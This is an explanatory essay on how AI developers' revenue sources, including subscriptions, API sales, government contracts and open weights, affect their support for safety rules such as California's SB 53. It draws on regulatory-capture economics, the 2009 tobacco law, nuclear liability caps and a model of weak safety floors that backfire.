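# How an AI company's revenue model shapes its appetite for safety standards

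## Four ways AI companies earn money and the safety rules they may face

An AI company's revenue model is its mix of income sources, meaning who pays it and for what. Two companies can train very similar systems but earn money from different customers on different terms, so an AI safety law may cost one far more than the other. When a legislature proposes such a law, this difference may affect which AI companies support it.

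In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a law on the gravest risks from the most capable AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, praised it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook, saw some good in the bill without endorsing it, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected, according to Wharton's *SB 53*, a commentary from the business school's Accountable AI Lab. Supporters cited safety and accountability, while opponents cited heavy burdens and the growing number of state laws. Income may be a further reason for these positions. An outsider who knows how a company earns its money and what kind of cost a rule would impose can work out this reason before the company takes a position.

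### How the money comes in

With consumer subscriptions, individuals pay a flat monthly fee to use a chat application, up to some limit. A heavy user uses more of the developer's computing than a light one but pays the same. Subscribers can cancel in a few clicks. The developer keeps a good deal of control after the sale because it runs the model and designs the application. It can scan conversations within its privacy terms, change the model overnight, add an age check or close an account. If a user comes to harm, there is no other company between that user and the developer.

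Most people who use these applications pay nothing. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion users a week, most of them on the free tier, according to the consultant Neely (2026) in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*. Advertising is one way to earn money from these users. It belongs with the consumer model because it involves the same users and product, and only the payer differs. Advertisers pay for views or clicks, so income rises with the time people spend in the application. Google and Meta grew rich this way, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic sells no advertisements, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no sign in the company's share prospectus that it plans to.

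Businesses mostly send requests to the developer's model through an API (application programming interface) and pay according to how much text the model reads and writes. Some also buy seats, paying a fixed fee per employee. Many of these customers are deployers, which build a product on someone else's model and sell or use it. The developer sees a deployer's traffic but often knows little about the person using the product. It can still refuse requests, slow them down or cut a customer off, but enforcement costs it revenue. Customers who broke Anthropic's policies or terms of service accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. On nine-month revenue of about $33.2 billion, that comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some outside experts suspect that much of this revenue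 comes from distillation, in which a rival queries a model an immense number of times to train its own.

It is not entirely clear how firmly business customers are tied to their AI suppliers. A long contract can hold a company, while consumers stay mostly out of habit. But Fried reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. Drawing on Reuters, 程 (2026) writes in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of the company's 2025 revenue. Some investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that also offer rival developers' models. If they are right, those customers could move a large share of their spending without much rebuilding.

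Government contracts resemble business sales, but with fewer buyers and longer negotiations. An agency pays for a term of service, a number of licences or work up to a ceiling value. Procurement rules make agencies slow to sign and usually slow to leave, but a single political decision can end the relationship, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon showed. How much the developer can see of an agency's use depends on where the model runs. On an ordinary cloud service, the developer sees roughly what it sees of any API customer. On a classified network, its staff may see nothing, so limits on use depend largely on the contract and on the safeguards the developer built into the model beforehand.

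A company that releases an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify the trained parameters. Because nobody has to pay for the download, the company earns money from something sold alongside it, such as hosting, technical support, custom versions or a commercial licence. A customer can drop the paid service and keep the model, because another host can run the same files. After release, the developer can't see how the files are used or recall them. It may still have legal duties for the release, because under SB 53, to "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators.

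All of these businesses depend on cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the processors on which models run and resell other companies' models through their marketplaces for a fee. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three marketplaces, whose owners are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. A cloud company can therefore earn from a rival's success. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, can too. Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX for computing to reach $3.1 billion a month, although either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

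### What the companies earn

Anthropic has published the most detail because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic's customers do compare suppliers.

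Businesses supply most of that money, more than 80% according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers worth more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026, and that about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. The five largest customers supplied around a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic has a smaller consumer audience than its main rivals. The research firm Emarketer, cited by MediaPost, forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. Business and consumer revenue overlap, because both companies and individuals pay for Claude Code, the programming tool that Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names as the biggest driver of growth.

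OpenAI's figures come from executives' remarks and press reports. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion through November 2026, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Neely, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told shareholders in August that consumers had supplied about 60% of revenue at the start of the year and businesses 40%, but that businesses now supplied most of it. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, adds that consumer revenue grew 20% in July over the month before and business revenue grew 32%. OpenAI had expected business revenue to match consumer revenue only at the end of the year.

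In early December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue now mattered more than the number of users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the same shift towards short-term income. Predicting OpenAI's positions from its reputation as a consumer company relies on an outdated division between AI companies.

The two companies' totals are not directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, because it regards itself as the seller. For some partner sales, OpenAI records only the portion it keeps, which in this example would be $80. Neither method is necessarily wrong, according to the accounting specialist Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Annualized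 figures also need care, because sales from one unusually busy month can be counted 13 times. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026).

The other large developers mix their revenue sources even more. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and also sells cloud computing, Gemini subscriptions and API access. Microsoft sells cloud computing and office software with AI built in, and resells models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta depends on advertising. For years it gave away the weights of its Llama models, but it has since retreated from that policy. xAI sells Grok chatbot subscriptions, API access, government services and advertising on the social network X. Mistral, a French company, releases some weights and charges businesses and governments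 for hosted or privately installed versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, publishes its weights and sells cheap API access to the same models.

Published revenue breakdowns are incomplete. Google and Microsoft report much of their income from models within larger cloud and software segments, and companies tend to count government sales as business sales. Predictions based on revenue should therefore use rough ranges for most shares.

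### What the rules demand, and when they cost money

A safety rule can cost a company money in three ways. Some costs are fixed: the company pays them once, or once a year, however many customers it has. Others grow with use, so that each additional request or user adds a little. A third sort arrives only after an accident. In symbols, the expected yearly cost of a rule is

F + vQ + pD

where F is the fixed cost, v the cost per unit of use, Q the amount of use, p the chance of a serious accident in the year and D what the company would then have to pay. The terms interact, since more use can also raise p.

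The lightest common rule requires developers to publish a safety policy. SB 53 requires this of "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that the law sets no standard for these explanations. But developers must follow their own policies, so an ambitious policy can create further costs later.

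The cost of writing and updating such a policy is almost entirely fixed, which favors large companies. If it cost $5 million a year, to pick an illustrative figure, a company earning $500 million would spend 1% of its revenue on it. Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, would spend less than a hundredth of 1%. Legislators can soften this effect by exempting smaller firms, but much depends on where they set the threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at $100 million. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo, so in one year it went from well under the final threshold to about nine times that amount. For a company near the threshold, whether it records cloud sales in full or in part could determine whether it is exempt.

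Incident reporting is also a transparency rule, because it requires disclosure without setting a level of safety. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Setting up the reporting system is a fixed cost. Monitoring costs grow with use, because more traffic produces more alarms for staff to examine, while each incident adds the cost of filing a report. Filing costs should be small under SB 53, because its final text limits several categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

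In an independent audit, an outside body assesses the developer or its models. SB 1047, the tougher California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one. SB 53 originally included an audit requirement starting in 2030, but it was dropped during negotiations. SB 53 now requires large developers only to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments. The cost of an audit is mainly fixed per year or per model, but it would grow with use if the auditor also had to examine how individual customers deploy the model. Developers may worry less about the fee than about the problems an auditor could find.

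Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, works differently, because a company that never has an accident may pay nothing. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product whose maker can owe compensation for defects. Insurance replaces this uncertain payment with a regular premium, which will tend to rise with use. Company size matters here too, because a $1 billion judgment would have taken less than 1% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026 but would exceed a full year's revenue at a developer just above California's threshold.

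A regulator can also fine a company for breaking a rule when nobody has been harmed. SB 53 caps these fines at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A cap this low will hardly influence a large developer's position on the bill, and the reputational damage from a public violation probably matters more.

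The strictest rules let a regulator block a release. The EU's AI Act, for instance, allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's availability or have its developer withdraw it. The fixed cost of dealing with the regulator is small compared with the lost sales, which grow with how much customers would have used the model. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model would have raised sales by a tenth, a thirty-day hold would cost the company about $550 million, and more if customers moved to a competitor. A delay would hurt each developer less if it applied to all of them.

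Preemption is the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same matter. It imposes no safety duty itself, and it saves most developers money. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed. At the state level, SB 53 similarly displaces city and county rules on frontier models. Wharton counts more than 100 AI-related laws in 38 states over twelve months, most of them on consumer protection and bias, and names Meta, OpenAI and Google among the companies that have pushed for federal preemption. A company would mainly save the fixed cost of complying with each state's laws separately. If the federal law also displaced state liability rules, the company would avoid some accident costs too, so the value of preemption depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws.

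The grid below pairs each of the six kinds of rule with each of the four revenue models. Each of its 24 cells holds a question whose answer helps to show whether that source of income makes a company more likely to support or oppose the rule. A company with mixed income needs several columns, each weighted by that source's share of revenue.

| Kind of rule and its main cost | Consumer subscriptions | Business and API sales | Government contracts | Open weights |
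|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy: fixed | Does it win or lose any subscribers? | Do customers already ask for one? | Does the agency already require one? | Can it cover modified copies? |
| Incident reports: fixed, then growing with use | How many alarms do free users generate? | Does the developer or the deployer report? | Does secrecy prevent a report? | Who would learn of the incident? |
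| Independent audit: mostly fixed | Would the public notice? | Does it help to close sales? | Do the agency's own tests count? | Which version does the auditor test? |
| Liability: after an accident | How many users could sue? | Who pays under the contract? | Can victims sue at all? | Does modification shift the blame? |
| Power to block a release: lost sales | Would subscribers switch? | Would customers switch? | Would the agency get an exemption? | Can anyone recall a download? |
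| Preemption: usually a saving | Which consumer laws would fall away? | Would customers keep their own state duties? | Do state rules reach federal work? | Which state rules cover a release? |

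## Why some industries ask to be regulated

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if the rule costs competitors more or prevents a harsher one. Economists began to work out these possibilities in the 1970s by studying industries such as airlines, trucking and used cars. Their explanations differ on which companies will welcome a rule, so it helps to know when each one applies.

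### Keeping competitors out

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can compel people, which no company can do. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, help in fixing prices, and action against substitute products, such as margarine in the case of butter producers. Control over entry is often worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms until little is left for each.

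The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal licenses, yet the number of licensed carriers had fallen for decades while freight grew.

Stigler also tested whether rules followed economic interests. By the early 1930s, every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which competed with railroads on short hauls. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where more roads had a good surface. These factors explained about half of the variation in these limits among the 48 states. But heavy trucks damage poor roads, which gives states a public reason to limit weight, so the test does not show that private interests alone shaped the rules.

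Stigler's best-known sentence, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", went further than the evidence. A fiftieth-anniversary commentary in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. Readers now treat the article as the founding text on regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

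Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) moderated Stigler's theory. In Peltzman's model, a politician wants support from both producers and consumers. Raising the regulated price pleases producers but angers consumers, so the politician stops where a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. The industry therefore gets a lower price than a cartel would set, and a well-organized public can turn the result against the industry. Most safety laws are compromises, as this version of the theory predicts.

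Stigler observed that small firms often receive favorable terms when their industry is regulated, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. California's SB 53 similarly exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties, so a large developer can't expect such a law to do much to keep small ones out. Regulation also fails to limit entry when regulators cannot find or stop the newcomers. Stigler's example was domestic service, and AI models that anyone can download pose a similar problem.

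### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule without excluding anyone. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 to a market leader's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its rivals' cost. If the rivals respond by raising their prices by $2, the leader can raise its own price by the same amount and earn $1 more per customer than before. In general, the leader gains on each sale when

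Δp > Δc

where Δp is the rise in the market price and Δc the rise in the leader's own cost per sale. It must also keep most of its sales. If it earned $5 per customer before the rule and $6 afterwards, it could lose up to a sixth of its customers and still come out ahead.

The explanation fails if rivals can avoid the rule, for instance by operating abroad, because prices then stay where they were. It also works differently for fixed costs, such as a yearly audit fee. The fee does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives nobody an immediate reason to raise prices. The leader benefits only if the fee drives some rivals out of business or discourages new ones from starting. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman sees this pattern in drug approval and banking. Large drug companies are far better able than small ones to bear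 the cost of proving that a medicine works, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

The US cotton dust standard is a well-studied case. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis, in textile mills. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million. Mills with modern machinery were already closer to the limits, so complying cost them less than it cost mills with old equipment. The industry's trade association challenged the standard in court and lost at the Supreme Court in 1981.

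Some textile companies may nevertheless have gained. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick, in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982), found that textile companies' share prices rose on news of the standard. They reasoned that higher costs would reduce output and raise prices, leaving the surviving mills more profitable. John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks re-examined the episode in 1986 and found no gain for the industry. The evidence for differences between firms is stronger. In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas studied workplace and environmental rules across many industries and found that the rules favored large, unionized firms over small, nonunion ones. A trade association's position is therefore a poor guide to what its individual members want.

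More recent evidence comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has required companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for handling personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology suppliers they used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Shortly after the law took effect, the sites' use of suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Concentration in the supplier market, measured as the sum of the squared market shares, rose by 17%. This measure rises when large companies take business from small ones.

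By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. App stores change for many reasons, so the direction of this result is more certain than its size.

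Although the largest companies made these gains under the GDPR, big American technology firms had lobbied to soften it while legislators were drafting it. In March 2019, ten months after it took effect, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called on other countries to adopt similar rules. Facebook had by then paid to comply with the GDPR, and would have spent less than a newcomer to comply with a similar law elsewhere. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects laws written for AI to entrench large companies too, and would rely instead on general rules such as those against fraud. The GDPR results support part of this argument, but they also suggest that the advantage can be temporary where regulators pay less attention.

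### When buyers and campaigners want a standard

A safety rule can also increase demand for a product. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) starts from the used-car market, in which sellers know whether a car is good and buyers do not. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to buyers, and the other half are bad and worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer about $7,000. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car then withdraw, leaving only bad cars, and the price drops to $4,000. Sellers of good cars lose sales they could have made if buyers had believed them.

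Hayne Leland applied this reasoning to professional licensing in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). A minimum standard removes the worst sellers and raises the average quality, so buyers will pay more. The standard does the most good when buyers care a great deal about quality and sellers can provide it cheaply, but it does harm when many buyers prefer a cheaper, lower-quality service. Leland also warned that an industry allowed to write its own standard may set it too high, because having fewer sellers raises its members' prices.

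This explanation predicts support for regulation from companies that already sell a safer product but cannot prove it. The case for a law is weaker when a warranty, a trusted brand or a private certificate can reassure buyers. Even then, a law may help because, unlike a private promise, it can bind a supplier to safety spending that its customers cannot observe.

Commercial supporters rarely win a law by themselves. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) describes the coalition they need. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable argument for the bans. Bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups do not need to meet, but their coalition depends on the details of the rule. Bootleggers would have lost their business under a ban strict enough to stop all drinking, even though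 the Baptists would have welcomed it.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Lawsuits forced Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, to release internal documents that give a rare view of how a company comes to support regulation. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as medical devices. Philip Morris and four competitors sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no such power. Soon after winning, Philip Morris began to ask for FDA regulation under a new law.

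In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone examined about 3,000 relevant company documents, most from 2000 and 2001. Philip Morris's main concern was its reputation, which affected its share price, political influence and employee morale. In a poll it commissioned in March 2001, the share of adults with an unfavorable view of the company fell from 50% to 35% when they learned it supported FDA regulation. The same research found that 63% thought regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), Malone urged caution about any bill that the world's largest tobacco company found acceptable.

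The documents also show that the company compared possible laws. It considered some regulation inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. It wanted to keep a 1965 preemption clause that stopped states from requiring their own pack warnings and that courts had read as blocking some lawsuits. When a Senate office proposed repealing the clause, the company's chief lobbyist promised to do everything possible to kill the bill.

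Companies often want one national rule. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), by E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, traces this wish among carmakers, who opposed federal limits on exhaust until states began to write their own. They then accepted a federal law, and in 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting separate standards for new cars. A national rule appeals less to companies if state rules are already alike or the federal law lets states add stricter requirements.

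Public health groups at first opposed the bills that Philip Morris preferred because those bills gave the FDA too little power. In 2004 the company and several of those groups backed the same, stronger bill, much as Yandle's theory would predict. The alliance was uneasy, and after an executive called the company their partner, the groups demanded that it stop using the word.

Congress passed the final version in June 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) listed its provisions soon afterwards, and the table compares them with what Philip Morris had asked for in 2001. The row on "light" labels draws on *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), a Congressional Research Service analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed.

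| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA may order reductions, but not to zero |
| Pack warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Large graphic warnings, front and back |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Prohibited |
| Marketing to adults | Few new limits | The FDA may restrict advertising and promotion |
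| State powers | Keep the 1965 preemption clause | States may regulate marketing, but not the product itself |

Philip Morris lost on several of these points and supported the law anyway. One possible reason is that the law exempted products on sale by February 15, 2007 from FDA approval, but required it for most later products unless they were substantially equivalent to an existing one. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which the company led.

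Philip Morris had about half of the US cigarette market, and the Congressional Research Service reported that the other large companies feared tight marketing limits would strengthen its lead. Advertising is one of the main ways a smaller brand can win customers from a famous one. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called an earlier version of the FDA tobacco bill "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades." Convenience Store News' *R.J. Reynolds Lobbies Against Tobacco Bill* reported that Philip Morris had agreed to pay for a tobacco farming buyout on condition that it came with FDA regulation. When Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued to overturn parts of the new law, Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, did not join them, according to *Tobacco Companies Sue FDA Over Ad Restrictions*.

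In its own documents, Philip Morris gave more weight to its image, lawsuits and predictability than to raising rivals' costs as reasons for supporting regulation. The claim that it wanted to raise rivals' costs comes mainly from the rivals. The documents do show that the company found its competitors' opposition useful because it made Philip Morris look more reasonable. Altria reported that Marlboro, its leading brand, had 41.8% of US retail cigarette sales in 2009, but one year's share cannot show how the law affected competition.

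### A cap on liability in return for oversight

Nuclear power companies accepted close regulation partly because it came with protection from lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a reactor's owner had to pay the public after an accident. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978) describes the Act's two purposes as protecting the public and encouraging the industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap helped attract private investment.

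In exchange, the owners must hold a federal license, carry insurance, and waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the damaged plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million in damages. After that, the owners of all 95 large US reactors contribute equally, up to $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. The total comes to about $16.3 billion per accident, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. Sharing the cost gives every owner a financial reason to want strict inspections at other companies' plants.

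In the expression F + vQ + pD, a liability cap lowers the accident payment D, while oversight raises the fixed cost F. The company benefits if its expected accident costs fall by more than its compliance costs rise. Suppose an accident that would cause $100 billion in damages has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A cap that limited the company's bill to $10 billion would save it an average of $9 million a year, so it would be worth paying up to that amount each year for oversight.

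Nobody knows what the real cap is worth. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, extrapolated from insurance premiums and an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They valued the cap at $60 million per reactor each year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the limit in 1988. In a comment with the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the value by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million figure to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

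Anthony Heyes then cast doubt on both estimates in an article for the Cato Institute (2002). The method assumes that insurers price the risk of a major accident correctly, but they have too little experience to know the true risk. Heyes's own guess ranged from half a cent to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. He was still sure that the cap is a subsidy, because it saves the owners insurance costs every year, whether or not an accident happens. The cap also gives them less reason to prevent the worst accidents, so prevention depends more on the safety regulator.

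The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at three US reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. The industry still considers the cap a condition for building new reactors. Congress meant it to last ten years, but has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2065.

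A company with few assets has less to gain than a rich one from accepting oversight in exchange for a cap on its liability. As Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so bankruptcy already limits its losses. A cap of $10 billion would do little for a firm worth $1 billion, while oversight would still cost it money. The trade also offers little where victims are unlikely to win in court, since the company then has little liability to limit.

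### When an industry gains and the public does too

A company's support for a rule is not enough reason to distrust it, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), although the explanations above could encourage that distrust. In their view, a finding of capture requires more than showing that a company profited. It requires evidence of what the public interest called for, evidence that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused this shift. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the same caution in its study of public comments on US AI policy.

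The cotton dust standard may have given some mills an advantage over others, but it also protected workers. The Supreme Court's 1981 opinion cited an estimate that 1 in 12 current and retired cotton mill workers had the most disabling form of byssinosis, and OSHA later found that the disease had become rare in the industry. Philip Morris certainly meant to shape the tobacco law, which meets one part of the test. It is harder to say whether the law moved away from the public interest. Glantz and colleagues criticize the law severely but also credit it with better warnings and limits on marketing to young people. The answer depends largely on whether the realistic alternative was a stronger law or no law.

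### Five questions for any company and any rule

The following questions turn these explanations into a prediction. They work best when someone answers them before looking at the company's public position.

1. Does the cost fall harder on rivals? Compare the cost per sale, and check whether the law exempts smaller or foreign competitors. If the cost is mostly fixed, ask whether it is large enough to make anyone leave the market. A company that bears more of the cost than its rivals will probably oppose the rule.

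2. Do customers pay for the assurance? Look for customers who ask about safety before buying, or who pay more for a certified product. If they cannot judge safety themselves and do not trust private certificates, a legal standard can bring in revenue. If they choose mainly on price, it probably won't.

3. Does the company already comply? The relevant cost is the additional one. A company that already publishes test results loses little when a law requires them, and may gain if its competitors have to start. It still gives up the freedom to stop later, which could become expensive if its finances worsen.

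4. Who bears losses after an accident? The company, its customers, an insurer, the government or the victims might pay. A company that expects to pay has a reason to accept oversight in return for a cap. If the losses already fall on others, it has little reason to make that trade and may resist a rule that shifts them back.

5. What weaker or stronger rule is the alternative? Suppose a bill would cost a company $20 million a year and bring it no benefit. If the alternative is no law, the company should oppose the bill. If its failure would leave an even chance of a stricter law costing $60 million, the expected cost of failure is $30 million, and the company should support the bill. The same company could therefore oppose a bill in one year and endorse it the next without any change in its revenue or its view of the risks.

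## Working out who gains when a rule falls on the model maker, the deployer or both

When a legislature proposes a safety rule, a company that sells model access through an API has to think about its customers as well as its rivals. Suppose a software firm adapts another company's general model to write up doctors' notes and sells the application to clinics. Both the model maker and the software firm, which is the deployer, have worked on the product's safety. A law can require a minimum level of safety from either company or both, and a requirement on one will change how much safety work the other does.

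Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyzed this situation as a game between one model maker and one deployer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied one model maker that serves several competing deployers. Both are theoretical papers that work out what profit-seeking companies would do under assumed costs and revenues, so they can indicate who gains from a rule but not how much they would gain in a real market.

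### One model maker and one deployer

The game begins when a regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies. The model maker then chooses how much safety to build into the model, which we can call x. The deployer sees this and raises the finished product to a safety level of y. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises with y, and the two companies share it. If either company walks away, both earn nothing. In symbols:

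Model maker's profit = δry − c₀x²

Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Here r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, δ is the model maker's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work at each company. Because of the squares, each further unit of safety costs more than the last. The units are arbitrary, and a single number represents all kinds of safety.

The simplest case sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and splits revenue equally, so the model maker earns y/2 − x² and the deployer earns y/2 − (y − x)². The deployer moves last, so its choice is solved first. Each extra unit of safety brings it half a unit of revenue at a marginal cost of 2(y − x), so it adds 0.25 regardless of what the model maker has done. The model maker can predict this and also receives half of any extra revenue, so it too stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.5/2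 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

### A floor for the deployer alone

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 it reached without a rule. This lets the model maker push all the safety work onto the deployer, which must then reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. Reaching 0.49 alone costs the deployer 0.49² = 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245. It stays because the remaining 0.0049 is slightly better than leaving. The model maker spends nothing and earns 0.245, about 31% more than before, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

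Laufer and colleagues say a safety rule backfires when it leads to a less safe product than no rule would. Laufer's explanation for a general audience in Fast Company Middle East is that the model maker does less on safety because it expects the deployer to "pick up the slack".

A drop of 0.01 is small, but a weaker floor can reduce safety more. The model maker earns half the floor if it contributes nothing and 0.1875 otherwise, so it prefers to contribute nothing whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor just over that level cuts safety by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, neither company changes its behavior, and if it is above 0.5, safety rises. Yildirim (2026) covered the research in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in July 2026. In this example, that headline is true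 of floors between 0.375 and 0.5, but not of weak rules in general.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the deployer will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, even if the split is unequal. The range of such floors is narrower when the model maker's share is small. At a 10% share, with the other numbers unchanged, it runs only from 0.475 to 0.5. In the paper's own worked example, the companies can also renegotiate the split after they learn of the 0.49 floor. The model maker then receives about 88% of the revenue and earns 0.370, while the deployer earns nothing.

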